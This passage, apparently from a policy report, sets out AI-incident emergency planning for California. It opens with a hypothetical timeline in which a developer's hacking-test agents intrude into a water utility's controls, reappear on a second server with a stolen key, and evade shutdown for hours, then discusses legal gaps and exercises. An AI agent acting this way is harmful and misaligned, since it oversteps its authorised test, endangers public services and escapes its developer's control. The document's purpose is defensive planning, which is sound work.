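| 5 | A technician finds hundreds of logins from a rented cloud server. The utility cuts its control network off from outside and calls Cal-CSIC. | Cal-CSIC declares Level 3 and calls the FBI, the cloud provider and the frontier developers | **Information:** there is no official list of developers. **Authority:** none of them has to answer |
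| 7 | Two developers say the agents aren't theirs, one is checking, and one hasn't answered. The cloud provider wants a legal request before it closes the account. | Cal OES warns every water utility in the state. A second one finds the same logins and disconnects in time | **Expertise:** nobody on duty can judge the two denials |
| 11 | Nobody has stopped the agents for six hours. | The incident rises to Level 4. The State Operations Center opens, and lawyers draft an emergency proclamation | **Authority:** its power to order a shutdown is untested, and it doesn't know whom to order |
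| 14 | The developer that was checking matches the logins to its own test, and stops the test. | Cal OES asks for a list of every outside system the agents reached | **Expertise:** it can't confirm that all the agents have stopped |
| 17 | The developer sends the list. On legal advice, it holds back the agents' transcripts. | Cal-CSIC warns three more organisations on the list | **Authority:** Cal OES can't demand the transcripts |
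| 20 | Agents become active again on a second rented server, using a stolen key to the developer's public service. | After a call from Cal-CSIC, the developer cancels the key and the cloud provider closes the account | **Information:** the first list left out this server |
| 34 | There has been no new activity for more than 12 hours. | The incident drops to Level 3, and the Governor doesn't sign the proclamation | **Expertise:** it still relies on the developer's word |
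| 38 | Two independent researchers start reading the transcripts at the developer's office. | Cal OES asks them whether other servers are likely | **Expertise:** it had no contract for such help, so finding them took a day |
| 46 | A second round of water samples comes back clean. | The county lifts the notice. The pumps still run by hand | Nothing specific to AI |
| 50 | The utility begins to restore its controls from an offline copy, one station at a time. | Cal-CSIC checks each station before it reconnects | **Information:** the researchers haven't finished |
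| 72 | The water has been safe for more than 24 hours, with no new agent activity. | Level 3 ends. Cal OES sets a date for the review | **Authority:** it may have no right to a report |

Most of the response that residents would have noticed came from the ordinary water emergency plan. The AI playbook came into use only at hour 5, and its best result was the warning that reached the second utility. That warning depended on a list of water utilities with working telephone numbers, and such a list costs very little.

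At hour 5, Cal-CSIC could have made a less disruptive request by asking every developer to pause its hacking tests until it had checked them. Withdrawing a public model could disrupt hospitals, but pausing an internal test would mostly delay the developer's own research. The developers might well have agreed, and in this case the pause would have stopped most of the agents nine hours earlier. The playbook should include this request as a standard first step whenever an unidentified agent attacks an essential service.

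Because nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report any of this to Cal OES unless the agents' behavior also met SB 53's test for deception. The state got its information because the utility called and a developer cooperated.

Developers, Cal OES and the Legislature would each have to fill some of the gaps. Developers could agree right away to share contact details, and Cal OES could sign contracts with independent researchers within months. Both steps would shorten the response considerably. But only the Legislature can require a developer to hand over its transcripts, and until it does, the plan has to work even if a developer refuses to share them.

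The case is also fairly easy for the state, because the developer answered its phone and found its own agents. If a thief had been running a stolen model, nothing like hour 14 would have happened. The incident would have stayed at Level 4 while utilities across the state ran disconnected from the internet, possibly for weeks. A planning team should work through that version too, mainly to find out how long the utilities could operate that way.

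### Writing it down and getting it approved

FEMA's fifth step is to prepare and review the plan. The longer explanations could go in an annex to the state's emergency operations plan, which would keep the playbook to a few printed pages, one for each level. A good test of the draft is to give it to a duty officer who has never seen it and watch how they handle an imaginary call about strange logins. If the officer has to ask what "weights" are, the draft needs more work.

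In the guide it wrote with CISA, FEMA advises emergency managers to consult their legal advisers both while preparing and during a response. SB 53, for instance, doesn't list counties or utilities among those who may receive incident reports, so the playbook needs warning messages that officials can send without passing on a report. The lawyers should also draft a request that cloud providers would accept even at night or on a weekend, and check it with the main providers beforehand.

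The state should publish the parts of the plan that explain how it will warn residents and how they can check that a warning is real. It should keep the engineers' telephone numbers and the list of which utilities use which AI systems confidential, since both would help an attacker.

### Testing the plan

The last step is to put the plan into effect and maintain it, which includes running exercises. These can start small, with a call drill in which a duty officer calls every number in the playbook one Sunday night and records who answers. In a tabletop exercise, the team talks through a scenario such as the water utility while a facilitator reveals new facts. In a functional exercise, people carry out their real tasks. For example, the utility would run its pumps by hand for a few hours, and a developer would try to find and stop harmless test agents.

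Each exercise needs a standard that participants can fail to meet. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, points out that a completed assessment can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together. Hsu favours shared exercise criteria for agencies and infrastructure operators. The state could use the objectives from the third step as its criteria. For example, if it takes 50 minutes to reach an engineer and the target is 30, the state knows it needs to shorten that delay.

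NIST, NSA and CISA already advise developers to run drills that cover everything from detection to reporting. A state could ask to join the reporting stage of a drill that a company is holding anyway. This would be much cheaper than organising its own, although the company would choose the scenario and might choose an easy one.

There is little public record of real AI exercises. CISA's two exercises and the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise on loss of control suggest that sharing information early is a central difficulty, but they offer little on water, hospitals or public warnings. There seems to be no published exercise in which a state emergency agency, a frontier developer and a utility worked through an incident together.

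Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have practised for the public and political reaction to a "catastrophic AI event". The event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that takes down services such as banking or the internet. It is encouraging that they take the possibility seriously, but practising for public anger doesn't prepare a company to help a county whose water has stopped. A state could reasonably ask the same leaders to rehearse giving that help as well.

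Even a well-run exercise is limited evidence. The simulated agents do only what the scriptwriter imagined, and a scriptwriter in early 2026 would probably not have thought of an improvised message board in a package store. Participants know the date in advance and are awake, and the developer has probably sent its most capable people. Agreeing to switch off a model in an exercise costs nothing, but a real shutdown could cost the developer millions of dollars an hour. An exercise also can't show how likely its scenario is, even if participants found it convincing.

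Planners can reduce some of these problems by holding an unannounced call drill, letting the on-call engineer take part instead of the head of security, and basing scripts on transcripts of real incidents. They should also revise the playbook after any incident at Level 2 or above and whenever the law changes. A yearly review would probably be too slow because AI systems are changing so quickly. The contact list is likely to go out of date first, so someone should check it every month.
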